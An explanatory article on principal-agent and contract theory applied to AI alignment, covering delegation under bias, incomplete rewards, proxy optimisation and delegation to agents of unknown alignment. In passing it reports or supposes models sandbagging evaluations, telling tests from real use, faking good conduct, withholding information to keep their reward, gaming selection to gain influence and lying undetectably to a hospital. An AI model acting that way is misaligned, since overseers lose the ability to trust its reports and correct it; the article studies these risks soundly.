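# Principal-agent models of AI alignment: eliciting human preferences and deferring to humans

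## Principals, agents and why AI alignment looks like an agency problem

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and the two differ in what they want or what they know. Patients depend on doctors in this way, shareholders on managers, and landlords on tenant farmers. Economists call the study of such relations agency theory. Artificial intelligence researchers have borrowed the theory to describe AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Like other principals, a person who hands a task to an AI system usually cannot watch every step, often knows less than the system about the task, and cannot be sure what its training has made it aim for.

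Ross (1973) posed the basic problem in general terms. The agent chooses a feasible act, the payoff depends partly on chance, and each side tries to maximise its own expected utility. In most versions the principal moves first. Arrow (1984) described in *The Economics of Agency* how the principal sets a rule that ties the agent's fee to what the principal will be able to observe, and the agent then acts knowing the rule.

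### Hidden action and hidden information

Arrow sorted agency problems by what the principal cannot see. In a hidden-action problem, the principal cannot see what the agent does. A patient, for example, cannot check whether a physician is as diligent as possible, and cannot infer it from the result of the treatment, because people recover or get worse for many reasons besides their care. In a hidden-information problem, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, so the principal may see exactly what the agent does and still be unable to judge it. Arrow's example is production in a planned economy, where factory managers know what their plants could produce and the planners do not. The managers have a reason to understate this capacity, since a plant with a modest target is easier to run.

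The usual remedy for hidden action is to pay by results, but this shifts risk onto the agent. A tenant farmer on a fixed rent has a strong incentive to work hard but bears all the risk of bad weather and low prices. Sharecropping splits that risk but weakens the incentive. Arrow acknowledged that practice departs far from the theory. Physicians fit the model almost perfectly, yet their fees do not depend on whether the patient gets better. Much of their incentive to treat patients well comes instead from professional ethics, which they absorb during their education, and from reputation.

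### When to let a biased expert decide

Another branch of the theory covers cases where the principal cannot reward results and can choose only who decides and within what limits. Bengt Holmström introduced this problem in 1977 and published it in 1984 as *On The Theory of Delegation*. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) describes the trade-off: the principal can use the agent's information only by giving the agent discretion, which also lets the agent bias the decision.

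In the standard example, θ is the state of the world, which determines the best action, and a is the action taken. The principal loses (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent knows θ but aims at θ + b, where b is the agent's bias. The principal knows only the mean of θ and its variance, σ².

A principal who decides alone does best to choose the average, which gives an expected loss of σ². If the agent decides, the action is always θ + b and the loss is b². Delegation is therefore better whenever the bias is smaller than σ, the standard deviation of the principal's uncertainty. For example, suppose the right number of physiotherapy sessions for a patient averages ten, with a standard deviation of two, and the therapist always prefers to give one more than the patient needs. Then σ = 2 and b = 1. A patient who chooses alone books ten sessions and has an expected loss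 of 4, compared with a loss of 1 if the therapist chooses. The patient would do better alone only if the therapist's bias exceeded two sessions. If the therapist is also somewhat unsure of the right number, the remaining variance adds to the expected loss from delegating, so the bias has to be weighed against how much more the agent knows than the principal.

If the principal doesn't know the agent's bias b, but knows it has mean m and variance v, the expected loss from full discretion is the average of b², which equals m² + v. Uncertainty about the bias therefore adds to the loss, just as a known bias does. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this decomposition to AI agents. An agent with a known bias of 1 causes an expected loss of 1, and so does an agent whose bias is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the bias is instead equally likely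 to be +3 or −3, the expected loss from delegating is 9, compared with 4 if the principal decides alone, even though the agent's average bias is zero.

That one-for-one exchange depends on the squared loss. If the loss grew in proportion to the error, and every possible bias were in the same direction, uncertainty about the bias's size would add nothing to the expected loss. The squared loss suits tasks where large errors are much worse than small ones.

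### Between full control and full discretion

The principal can also give the agent limited discretion. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that when the principal cannot commit to payments that depend on the decision, the contracting problem reduces to choosing a permitted set of actions from which the agent may pick. Holmström had solved the case in which θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, losses are quadratic and the bias is constant. The best permitted set in that case is an interval with a cap on high actions.

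A cap at c binds when the agent's target, θ + b, is above c, which means θ is above c − b. Knowing only that the cap binds, the principal would expect θ to be halfway between c − b and 1. The best cap is the action the principal would choose given that expectation, so c = (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b. A larger bias therefore lowers the cap and leaves the agent less discretion. At b = 0.5, the cap equals the principal's own best guess.

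The principal could also ask the agent what θ is and then decide. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the case where the better-informed party can only talk. Exact reports are not credible, because an agent whom the principal believed would overstate θ. The agent can credibly reveal only which interval θ lies in. With b = 0.1 in the uniform case, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the principal responds with 0.15 and 0.65. An agent who sees θ = 0.3 wants 0.4, which is midway between those responses, so it is indifferent between the messages. An agent who sees a lower θ prefers the first response and one who sees a higher θ prefers the second, so neither has a reason to lie. Once b reaches 0.25, no informative message is credible.

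The expected losses under each arrangement, for three sizes of bias, are these:

| Bias b | Decide alone | Ask, then decide | Full discretion | Discretion up to 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

When the bias is small, handing over the decision beats asking for advice by a factor of three. Dessein (2002) proved in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that, more generally, a principal prefers delegating to communicating as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the last row, full discretion produces nearly twice the loss of deciding alone, but capped discretion produces slightly less. A principal who considered only full discretion and deciding alone would therefore wrongly refuse to delegate.

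Whether the best set of permitted actions is an interval depends on the setting. Alonso and Matouschek find that intervals are optimal when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) shows that when the state can take only a few values, the best set never lets the agent take its favorite action.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Requiring human approval may therefore have drawbacks as a safeguard for AI, although Dessein assumes that the principal knows how biased the agent is, which people who use AI systems generally do not.

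A principal can also have the right to decide but little control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, the principal and the agent both spend effort to learn which projects are good. An informed principal picks the project that suits the principal best. An uninformed principal rationally approves whatever the agent proposes, because choosing blindly could be worse. Suppose the principal becomes informed with probability 0.2 and the agent with probability 0.5. Then the principal's choice prevails in 20 cases out of 100 and the agent's in 40, while in the remaining 40 neither knows enough to act. The agent decides twice as often as the principal without having any formal right to. Overload and urgency increase the agent's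 real authority further. Giving the agent the formal right as well makes the agent investigate harder, because the principal can no longer overrule what the agent finds, but the principal loses control.

When information takes effort to acquire, a principal can do better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one. Ball and Gao show this for a range of cost functions, in a model where the agent starts out ignorant and can exert effort to learn the state. The principal can remove the decision an ignorant agent would favour from the permitted set, which makes staying ignorant worse for the agent. A small bias separates that decision from the principal's own favourite, so removing it harms the principal less.

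### What the terms refer to in AI

Writers on AI identify different people as the principal. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) treat the designer as the principal, the AI system as the agent, and the specification of rewards in training as the contract, which is unavoidably incomplete. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) start with the user as the principal, who consults a system whose preferences someone else has shaped. Dylan Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term most broadly, for the person or people on whose behalf the system acts. That can be a developer, a customer, or both.

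The contract also takes more than one form. During training, a developer rewards some behaviours more than others. Once the system is in use, people mostly set permissions, for instance by allowing it to read a mailbox but not to make payments. Bergemann and colleagues treat both as a schedule of rewards, in which a forbidden action carries a reward of minus infinity. These permissions are Holmström's permitted set applied to AI systems.

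Hidden action occurs when an agent runs several hundred commands and nobody reads the log. Hidden information covers what the agent knows about the task and what kind of agent it is. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the agent's private information includes its preferences, the actions it can take and how much it can learn about the world.

Applying the word "preferences" to an AI system needs some defence, and Bergemann and colleagues offer two readings of it. On the literal reading, the system's preferences are its rewards. But a language model first learns to predict text, and further training then changes it in complicated ways, so its aims may differ from anything a developer wrote down. Hadfield and Koh point to an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to put security flaws into code. The model later suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin,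 although its new training had concerned only code.

The other reading comes from the economics of revealed preference. If a system's choices are coherent enough, an observer can describe them as if the system were maximising some utility function, and "preferences" is shorthand for that pattern. Hadfield and Koh cite mixed evidence on whether current models are coherent enough. Mazeika and colleagues found behaviour consistent with expected utility maximisation, while Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell questioned whether models have stable preferences that anyone can steer.

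The results differ in how much they assume about the AI system. The formula m² + v holds for any system that misses by b, whatever the reason, so it doesn't require the system to have preferences. The argument for a cap assumes that the system takes the permitted action it ranks highest. Sobel and Crawford's result needs the much stronger assumption that the system anticipates how the principal will react to a message. Even there, according to Bergemann and colleagues, selection can substitute for foresight, because if developers retrain systems whose misconduct they detect, the misconduct that remains is the kind that escapes detection, whether or not any system planned it.

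An adviser can be biased without malice. Immorlica and colleagues describe one whose training rewarded answers that seemed helpful at the time rather than ones that proved helpful later. Such a system may emphasize a product's surprising features because doing so makes its advice convincing. In their numerical example, a rational user gains nothing from consulting it, although everything it reports is accurate.

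### How AI agents differ from human ones

An employer takes a worker's tastes more or less as given and designs the contract around them, whereas an AI developer tries to shape the agent's tastes directly. Hadfield and Koh note that designers can in theory choose an AI agent's preferences flexibly, and that the agent need not dislike work, which would remove the most familiar reason for monitoring human employees. In terms of the example, the developer can try to remove b through training, but training is imperfect, and whatever it leaves uncertain shows up in v. An agent that is indifferent to effort also won't necessarily do its best. Researchers have caught models deliberately underperforming in evaluations where a high score would bring restrictions, much as Arrow's factory managers would.

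Rewards also differ between the two settings. In the classical theory the principal pays the agent, and much of the analysis concerns how to get the most incentive for the money. A numerical reward in training need not cost anything and has no upper limit. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that rewards are limited instead by what the designer can measure. A designer who could measure both the action and the state exactly could set a reward for every combination of the two and obtain the ideal outcome. If the designer can measure neither, rewards are useless. Most tasks worth delegating presumably fall between these extremes.

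AI agents can also be copies of one system, and averaging their actions doesn't remove the biases they share. Suppose a principal averages the actions of 100 agents whose biases are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The errors largely cancel, and the expected loss falls to 0.01. If the 100 agents are copies and share one bias, the expected loss stays at 1. Hadfield and Koh worry about shared errors across a whole economy. They cite the 2010 "flash crash" as a precedent, in which automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

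However, a developer can test an AI agent before relying on it, in far more situations and at far lower cost than an employer could try out a job candidate, and with stakes that mirror the real ones. Bergemann and colleagues build their theory on an asymmetry that limits what such tests can show: a system can conceal a capability but cannot fake one it lacks. A system that passes a test therefore has the capability, but one that fails may be hiding it. Good conduct in a test is weaker evidence than demonstrated ability, because a misaligned system can imitate good conduct, and frontier models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance.

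In the worked example, everyone knows that the principal wants a = θ. With AI systems, working out what the principal wants is often the hardest part, and b may reflect a system's ignorance of those wishes as much as any conflict with them. Agency theory applied to AI therefore has to answer how an agent can learn what its principal wants, which the classical models mostly skip, as well as which decisions to delegate and within what limits, which they were built to answer. It also has to cover the agent's choices as well as the principal's. Holmström's principal chooses how much discretion to give the agent, whereas an AI agent that already has the power to act, but is unsure what its principal wants, must choose when to hand the decision back.

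## Objectives that leave things out: contract models of misalignment

An agent can pursue its stated goal faithfully and still fail its principal if the goal leaves out something the principal cares about. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the points the game gives for hitting targets along the course. The system learned to circle around hitting targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a reward function like this one is an incomplete contract. Economists and legal scholars have studied such contracts for decades, and much of what they learned carries over to AI.

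### Why contracts and reward functions have gaps

A complete contract is an enforceable one that sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. It would align the agent with the principal perfectly, but people can rarely write one. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it leaves out that the buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas and that neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane has wiped out the crop.

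Contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee everything, and because drafting another clause can cost more than it is likely to save. Parties also omit clauses whose conditions no court could verify. They sometimes leave gaps on purpose, when they plan to renegotiate once they know more or trust a judge to decide later with better information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find counterparts to these reasons in AI. Designers overlook side effects, stop adding cases to save engineering time, and omit goals that no known training method can teach. They also release systems expecting to revise the reward later.

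Strategic silence carries over less easily to AI. A party to a contract may not mention a missing case because doing so would reveal something useful to the other side, whereas designers don't bargain with their systems. However, a system that predicted a change to its reward could withhold information to keep its current reward.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore see misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable. Designers should look for the incomplete reward that works best, much as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

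### How law and custom fill the gaps

Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and one day a vase stands in its path. Its reward depends only on boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover paid per box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases, would walk around it because human contracts include implied terms. A mover who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job, damage their reputation or feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they make the agreement, so neither has to think of vases in advance. Implied terms also protect the agent, since nobody would expect the mover to finish the job after the principal had locked the door.

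To fill gaps in the same way, an AI system would first have to predict how a community would judge an action that its reward doesn't cover. That judgement can depend on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. But the patients might hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider writing the norms into the system as hopeless as writing a complete contract. Learning one principal's preferences would not be enough either, because norms are patterns of behaviour in a group.

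The system would also have to count predicted disapproval against an action. Fines and lost work give people a reason to do this, but are hard to transfer to a machine. Guilt may be easier to imitate, because a designer could assign a loss to any action that the system predicts people would judge wrongful. Language models have since made the first requirement, predicting disapproval, much easier to meet, because the text they learn from is full of judgements about right and wrong. The second is still hard, since a system can predict disapproval correctly and ignore it.

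Another remedy from economics doesn't rely on norms. When a contract can't cover the agent's important decisions, the principal can sell the firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences. For a system that tags photographs on a social network, the equivalent would be a reward that also depends on the network's size, advertising revenue and press coverage. When Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, it probably hurt the company on all such measures, but a reward for tagging accuracy alone would have counted the incident as a few ordinary errors. The broader reward is still a proxy objective, because it leaves out harms that don't affect the company's finances.

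A more speculative idea is to detect misalignment by how willing a system is to ask for human input. Being overruled is worse for a misaligned system than for an aligned one, because the human's choice is further from its own, so willingness to ask might signal alignment. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system could exploit a simple count of requests by asking only when it already agrees with the human.

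### Why strong pay for a measured task can backfire

Leaving a goal out of the reward does more damage when the reward for the remaining goals is strong. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed this point to explain why many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employer could measure their output. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which supporters expected to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of what the tests covered.

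In the model, the agent divides effort between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂. The wage is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate α times measured performance. The sharpest result concerns a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's attention to detail. Holmström and Milgrom assume that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless, however prompt. They also assume that the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how that work is divided between the two tasks.

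For example, suppose the contractor is willing to work ten hours, and the job's value is t₁ × t₂. If the wage is fixed, the homeowner can ask for five hours on each task, for a value of 25. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts every hour into t₁. Even if the contractor then works twelve hours instead of ten, the value is 12 × 0 = 0. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

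That result is extreme because an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. In the more general case, when the agent puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are how much the principal gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task makes the other harder. The denominator reduces the bonus when the agent dislikes risk (r) and the measurement is noisy (σ²).

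If there is no noise and B₁ = B₂ = C₂₂ = 1, the best rate is 1 when the tasks don't interfere with each other and 0.5 when C₁₂ = 0.5. If C₁₂ stays at 0.5 but the unmeasured task is three times as valuable, the rate falls to −0.5, so the principal does best to penalise the output it can measure. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger. How strongly to reward a measurable goal, if at all, therefore depends on how pursuing it affects the goals nobody can measure.

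Fast-food chains fit the theory well. Franchisees at the time paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives on sales or profit. Paying those managers a commission would have given them a reason to neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which a franchisee owns and so has a reason to protect.

Principals have tools besides the bonus rate. Holmström and Milgrom show that an employer should group easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives, and put the rest into another job with weak ones. The employer can also forbid competing activities, which matters most when the main work is hard to measure. For an AI agent, the equivalent of forbidding activities is a smaller set of permitted actions.

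Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the result to a self-driving car. A designer can easily reward quick arrival, but not the courtesies that keep traffic flowing, so a deliberately weak reward for speed may produce better driving overall. The fixed wage is harder to copy because it relies on people doing some unmeasured work without a bonus, whereas a system trained from scratch on a constant reward would learn nothing. A language model is closer to the human case, since it has learned a good deal of human behaviour before any rewards begin. Another option is to optimise the proxy less strongly, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for limiting optimisation power.

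### When optimising a proxy makes things worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how much harm an omission can do if the agent optimises as hard as it can. The principal cares about L attributes of the world but can put only some of them into the agent's objective. More of any attribute is better for the principal, but a shared constraint limits how much of everything is possible. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The agent changes the world step by step until its proxy objective is as high as it can go.

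Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could reduce it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score better.

For example, suppose a coding agent has 20 hours of computing time to divide between a program's features and its security. Each attribute's score is the base-2 logarithm of the hours spent on it, so every doubling of the hours adds one point. The principal's utility is the sum of the two scores, but the agent's proxy counts only the features score. The initial plan gives 8 hours to each attribute and leaves 4 unused.

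| Hours on features | Hours on security | Proxy score | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 12 | 8 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 19 | 1 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 19 hours 59 minutes | 1 minute | 4.32 | −1.59 |

At first the agent uses the idle hours, and the principal gains. Then it begins taking hours from security, and by 16 hours the gain is gone. The last step adds only 0.07 to the proxy but lowers the principal's utility by nearly 6 points. The best split, ten hours each, would have given a utility of 6.64. The harm requires both an incomplete objective and attributes that compete for shared resources, as *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* also notes. If security had its own hours, ignoring it would have done no harm.

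The second theorem gives the general condition for such losses, which is that for every level u, the feasible states worth at least u to the principal form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad for the principal. In the example, neither score can exceed 4.32, so a state worth at least u can't have a score below u − 4.32 on either attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every utility level, however low, optimisation eventually pushes the principal's utility down to that level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

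The paper illustrates the result with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Whichever two attributes the proxy included, total utility rose at first and eventually fell below its starting point.

The theorem doesn't predict that a particular proxy will do harm unless one also knows how far the neglected attributes can fall. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses the same arithmetic as the example above to show that a proxy can leave the principal better off. Suppose the plan starts with four hours for each attribute, and security must get at least one hour. Utility then rises from 4 to 4.25, because the one-hour minimum stops the agent before it does net harm.

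Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a lowest value. If there is a limit to how bad things can be, the theorem doesn't apply, but optimising a proxy can still lead to a much worse outcome than the principal could have had. The pattern in the table seems more general than the theorem. The theorem adds the possibility of unlimited loss, but only by assuming that things can get worse without limit.

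Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes help. One is to make the agent leave the omitted attributes as they are. In the example, security stays at 8 hours, features get 12, and the principal's utility is 6.58, close to the maximum. But it is hard to tell an agent to preserve a long list of things that nobody has written down.

The other change is to let the principal revise the proxy as the agent works, but this alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. In the worst case, the agent destroys a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the principal's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy. The principal can then make steady gains by putting in the proxy whichever attributes currently matter most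 relative to the resources they use. With 12 hours on features and 8 on security, the next hour is worth more on security, so the principal makes security the proxy. The agent moves hours from features to security, and the principal stops it at 10 hours each. If the principal checked too late, the agent might already have moved to 4 hours on features and 16 on security, bringing utility back to 6.

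Combining the two changes leads to the best possible state, but it requires a lot of both the agent and the principal. The agent must hold everything outside the current proxy constant, work slowly enough for the principal to react, and not interfere with revisions. The principal must see the whole state of the world and know which attributes matter most at each step, although people often can't say what they want that precisely.

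### When the right objective gives the wrong training

The problems so far have come from what the objective omits, but *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that even a correct objective can make a system worse when developers use it in training. The paper studied classifiers, which assign an input such as an X-ray to a category. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than a false alarm, so developers often count errors on pneumonia cases more heavily during training, assuming that a system trained on the human's priorities will serve those priorities better.

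Autor and colleagues compared two ways of weighting one category 99 to 1 against the others. In the first, they applied the weights while training the classifier. In the second, they trained it without weights, so that it learned ordinary probabilities, and applied the weights to its predictions afterwards. They scored both methods on the weighted objective, which the first had trained on directly. They tested deep neural networks on a public collection of chest X-rays, and transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small labelled images. The figures below are averages over five training runs. Classification utility is the weighted value of the final decisions.

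| Weighted category | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in classification utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

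Applying the weights afterwards gave a lower average loss in every case, but the largest percentage reductions are less impressive than they look. The CIFAR-10 classifier was already nearly perfect, so cutting its loss by 27% hardly changed its decisions. The pneumonia result matters more in practice because the classifier's decisions also improved.

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating a classifier's two jobs, learning how likely each category is and choosing what to predict. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn. If the true probability of pneumonia is q, the best prediction under 99-to-1 weights is 99q/(99q + 1 − q). A patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia gets a prediction of 0.92, and one with a 50% chance gets 0.99, compared with 0.10 and 0.50 without weights. Because telling these patients apart barely changes the weighted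 prediction, training gives the classifier little incentive to learn the difference.

The human's priorities still have to enter at some stage, since unweighted training with no later adjustment did significantly worse on the weighted objective than weighted training. The experiments cover only classification, where a short formula can apply the weights after training. An agent that takes many steps in an open-ended task has no list of categories to reweight, and nobody has yet shown that training and weighting can be separated there. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that training directly on a correctly stated objective is always best.

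### How large can agency losses get?

The proxy theorem allows unlimited losses, whereas most of agency theory finds modest ones. This difference underlies a dispute between the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a gradual catastrophe, which is the multitask problem on the scale of a whole society. Machine learning is good at achieving goals that people can measure over short periods, because it can try a huge number of strategies. For example, it can more easily find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice than help Bob work out whether he should. In his scenario, as such systems take over more of the economy, proxies gradually become worse measures of what they once stood for. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security.

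In a second stage, influence-seeking systems spread because they game whatever standard people use to select them. Eventually many of them fail at the same time, and people cannot recover control.

Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this doesn't fit the large literature on agency problems. Agents earn agency rents, payments beyond what the job would otherwise require, when principals and rival agents can't see everything they know and do. Hanson expects these rents, and the other losses from imperfect agents, to grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If AI doubles what people get done, they lose about twice as much to agency problems and are still better off. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so already as clever as possible, yet the losses in these models are typically limited. Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a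 king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. It is far from obvious that more capable advisers would leave the child worse off. Hanson argues that those who think AI will be different should have to show why.

The example looks less reassuring if there are other kingdoms. When a neighbouring ruler hires brilliant advisers, the child has to hire some too, and must defer to them on matters the child no longer understands. The child may also stay rich while losing any real say in how the kingdom runs. In Christiano's scenario, even ordinary rents could accumulate until AI systems controlled most of the world's wealth, and the main harm would come later, from what they did with it. Agency models estimate the rents an agent can extract from a job, but not what the agent does with them.

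An older fear is of a sudden accident, in which a powerful system finds a disastrous way to reach its goal. Most agency models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows every action the agent could take. A principal who foresees all the options can always refuse a contract that would leave it worse off than having no agent, so the modest losses in these models are weak evidence against such an accident. A few economists have modelled principals who are unaware of some of the agent's actions, but the harm in those models follows almost directly from that assumption. The main uncertainty is whether people will overlook a catastrophic action, and no such model can resolve it.

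Agency models also rarely have an agent that reasons better than its principal. When the two differ in ability, the principal is usually more capable, as when a firm exploits its customers' mistakes. The models' results depend on details, so a bound found for sales staff or managers may not hold for AI agents. It is unclear whether agency problems would be better or worse with AI agents. AI systems are easy to copy, and competition between copies could drive rents down. But copies of one system might coordinate easily, and Hanson acknowledges that agency problems get worse when agents can coordinate.

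Another doubt is that most of the theory assumes courts will enforce the contract. That may hold while AI systems are about as capable as people, or while other AI systems help to enforce the rules, but it would fail if a system became too powerful for any institution to punish. One answer is that people would stop using agents they could not hold to an agreement. Another is that an AI agent's contract is mostly its training, which needs no court. But training reinforces only the reward its designers wrote, so the contract is still incomplete if that reward leaves something out.

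Hanson's demand for a model is reasonable, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell partly meet it with a model in which the principal's losses grow as the agent optimises harder. But those losses occur only while the principal leaves the proxy in place. A principal who can see the damage and stop the agent in time loses little. Hanson's bound and Christiano's scenario therefore differ largely in whether people notice the harm while they can still act. Christiano doubts that they will, and on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) he compared the future economy to one in which people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, he argued, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the system they had built would be powerful enough to stop them from reversing course.

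## How much to delegate when the agent's alignment is unknown

A principal who may be unable to reclaim a decision after delegating it has to judge the agent beforehand, usually without knowing its bias. Since 2024, economists and philosophers have modelled how such a principal can choose which decisions to delegate, limit the agent's options and information, test the agent first, or have another system monitor it.

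### Handing over every decision, or only some

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a principal who weighs how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely the agent's values match the principal's, and the agent's reach (the range of decisions and options open to it). The principal is uncertain about all three, and delegates if the expected payoff is higher than that of making the decision without the agent.

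Universal delegation means being willing to hand over any decision. Even when the agent has exactly the principal's values, this requires what Dorst and colleagues (2021) call total trust, which means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the principal comes to expect that too.

An example from Herrmann and colleagues shows how demanding this is. A principal who thinks rain is 50% likely will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price not yet announced. The agent puts the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. The principal believes the agent is badly underconfident, because it always rains when the agent's estimate is 60% and never rains when the estimate is 40%. At a price of 0.5, the agent buys exactly when rain is coming and gains 0.25 on average, whereas the principal would break even without the agent. At prices above 0.6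 or below 0.4, the agent does what the principal would have done anyway. The principal should therefore delegate every bet of this kind.

The two still disagree, though. On learning that the agent's estimate was 60%, the principal would pay 0.9 for the ticket, and the agent would refuse. Suppose instead that the ticket costs 0.9 and the sale goes through only if the agent's estimate is 60%. The principal would buy, for an expected gain of 0.05, but the agent would decline. A principal who delegates every possible decision therefore misses this gain.

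The condition is even stricter when values may also differ. Herrmann and colleagues prove that it then requires the principal, after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, to agree with the agent about which of any two actions is better. Few principals could expect to agree this fully with another person, let alone an AI system.

Context-specific delegation requires much less of the agent, which only has to do better than the principal on average over the decisions that are likely to come up. A misaligned agent can meet this standard if it has access to better options. In another of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box unless its expected payoff is negative. Alice has access to three boxes, with expected payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob has access to the same three and two more, with expected payoffs of 2.5 and 5. If every available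 box is equally likely to come up, a decision is worth 0.67 on average to Alice and 1.9 to Bob. Alice should therefore let Bob decide even if he keeps a fee of 1.2 each time.

Reach can also be a reason not to delegate. An AI system may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, or may face situations that a person never would, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. A trial that compares a person and an AI system on the same task doesn't measure these differences. The principal can learn from experience whether delegating routine decisions is worthwhile, but Herrmann and colleagues caution that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

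### Limiting what the agent can choose and see

Suppose a hospital knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients and fails for the rest. A successful treatment is worth 1, a failed one is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Treating everyone would yield an average of −0.2 per patient, so without more information the hospital does best to treat nobody.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a case where the hospital brings in an AI system that may be helpful or hostile. The hospital gives the system an extra piece of data that splits patients into two groups, one with 40% of patients and the other with 60%. The hospital asks the system how likely treatment is to succeed in each group, and treats any group in which success is more likely than not.

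In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients the treatment helps, and the system reports this. The hospital treats them and gets 0.4. In the worst case, the data are just as informative, but the system reports that the treatment works for two-thirds of the larger group and for nobody in the smaller one. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits what the hospital already knows and nobody can detect the lie. The hospital treats the larger group, the treatment fails every time, and the hospital gets −0.6.

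Fudenberg and Liang model a principal who scores each arrangement by a weighted average of its best and worst cases, without assigning a probability to misalignment. In this example, a principal who puts more than 40% of the weight on the worst case should not use the system.

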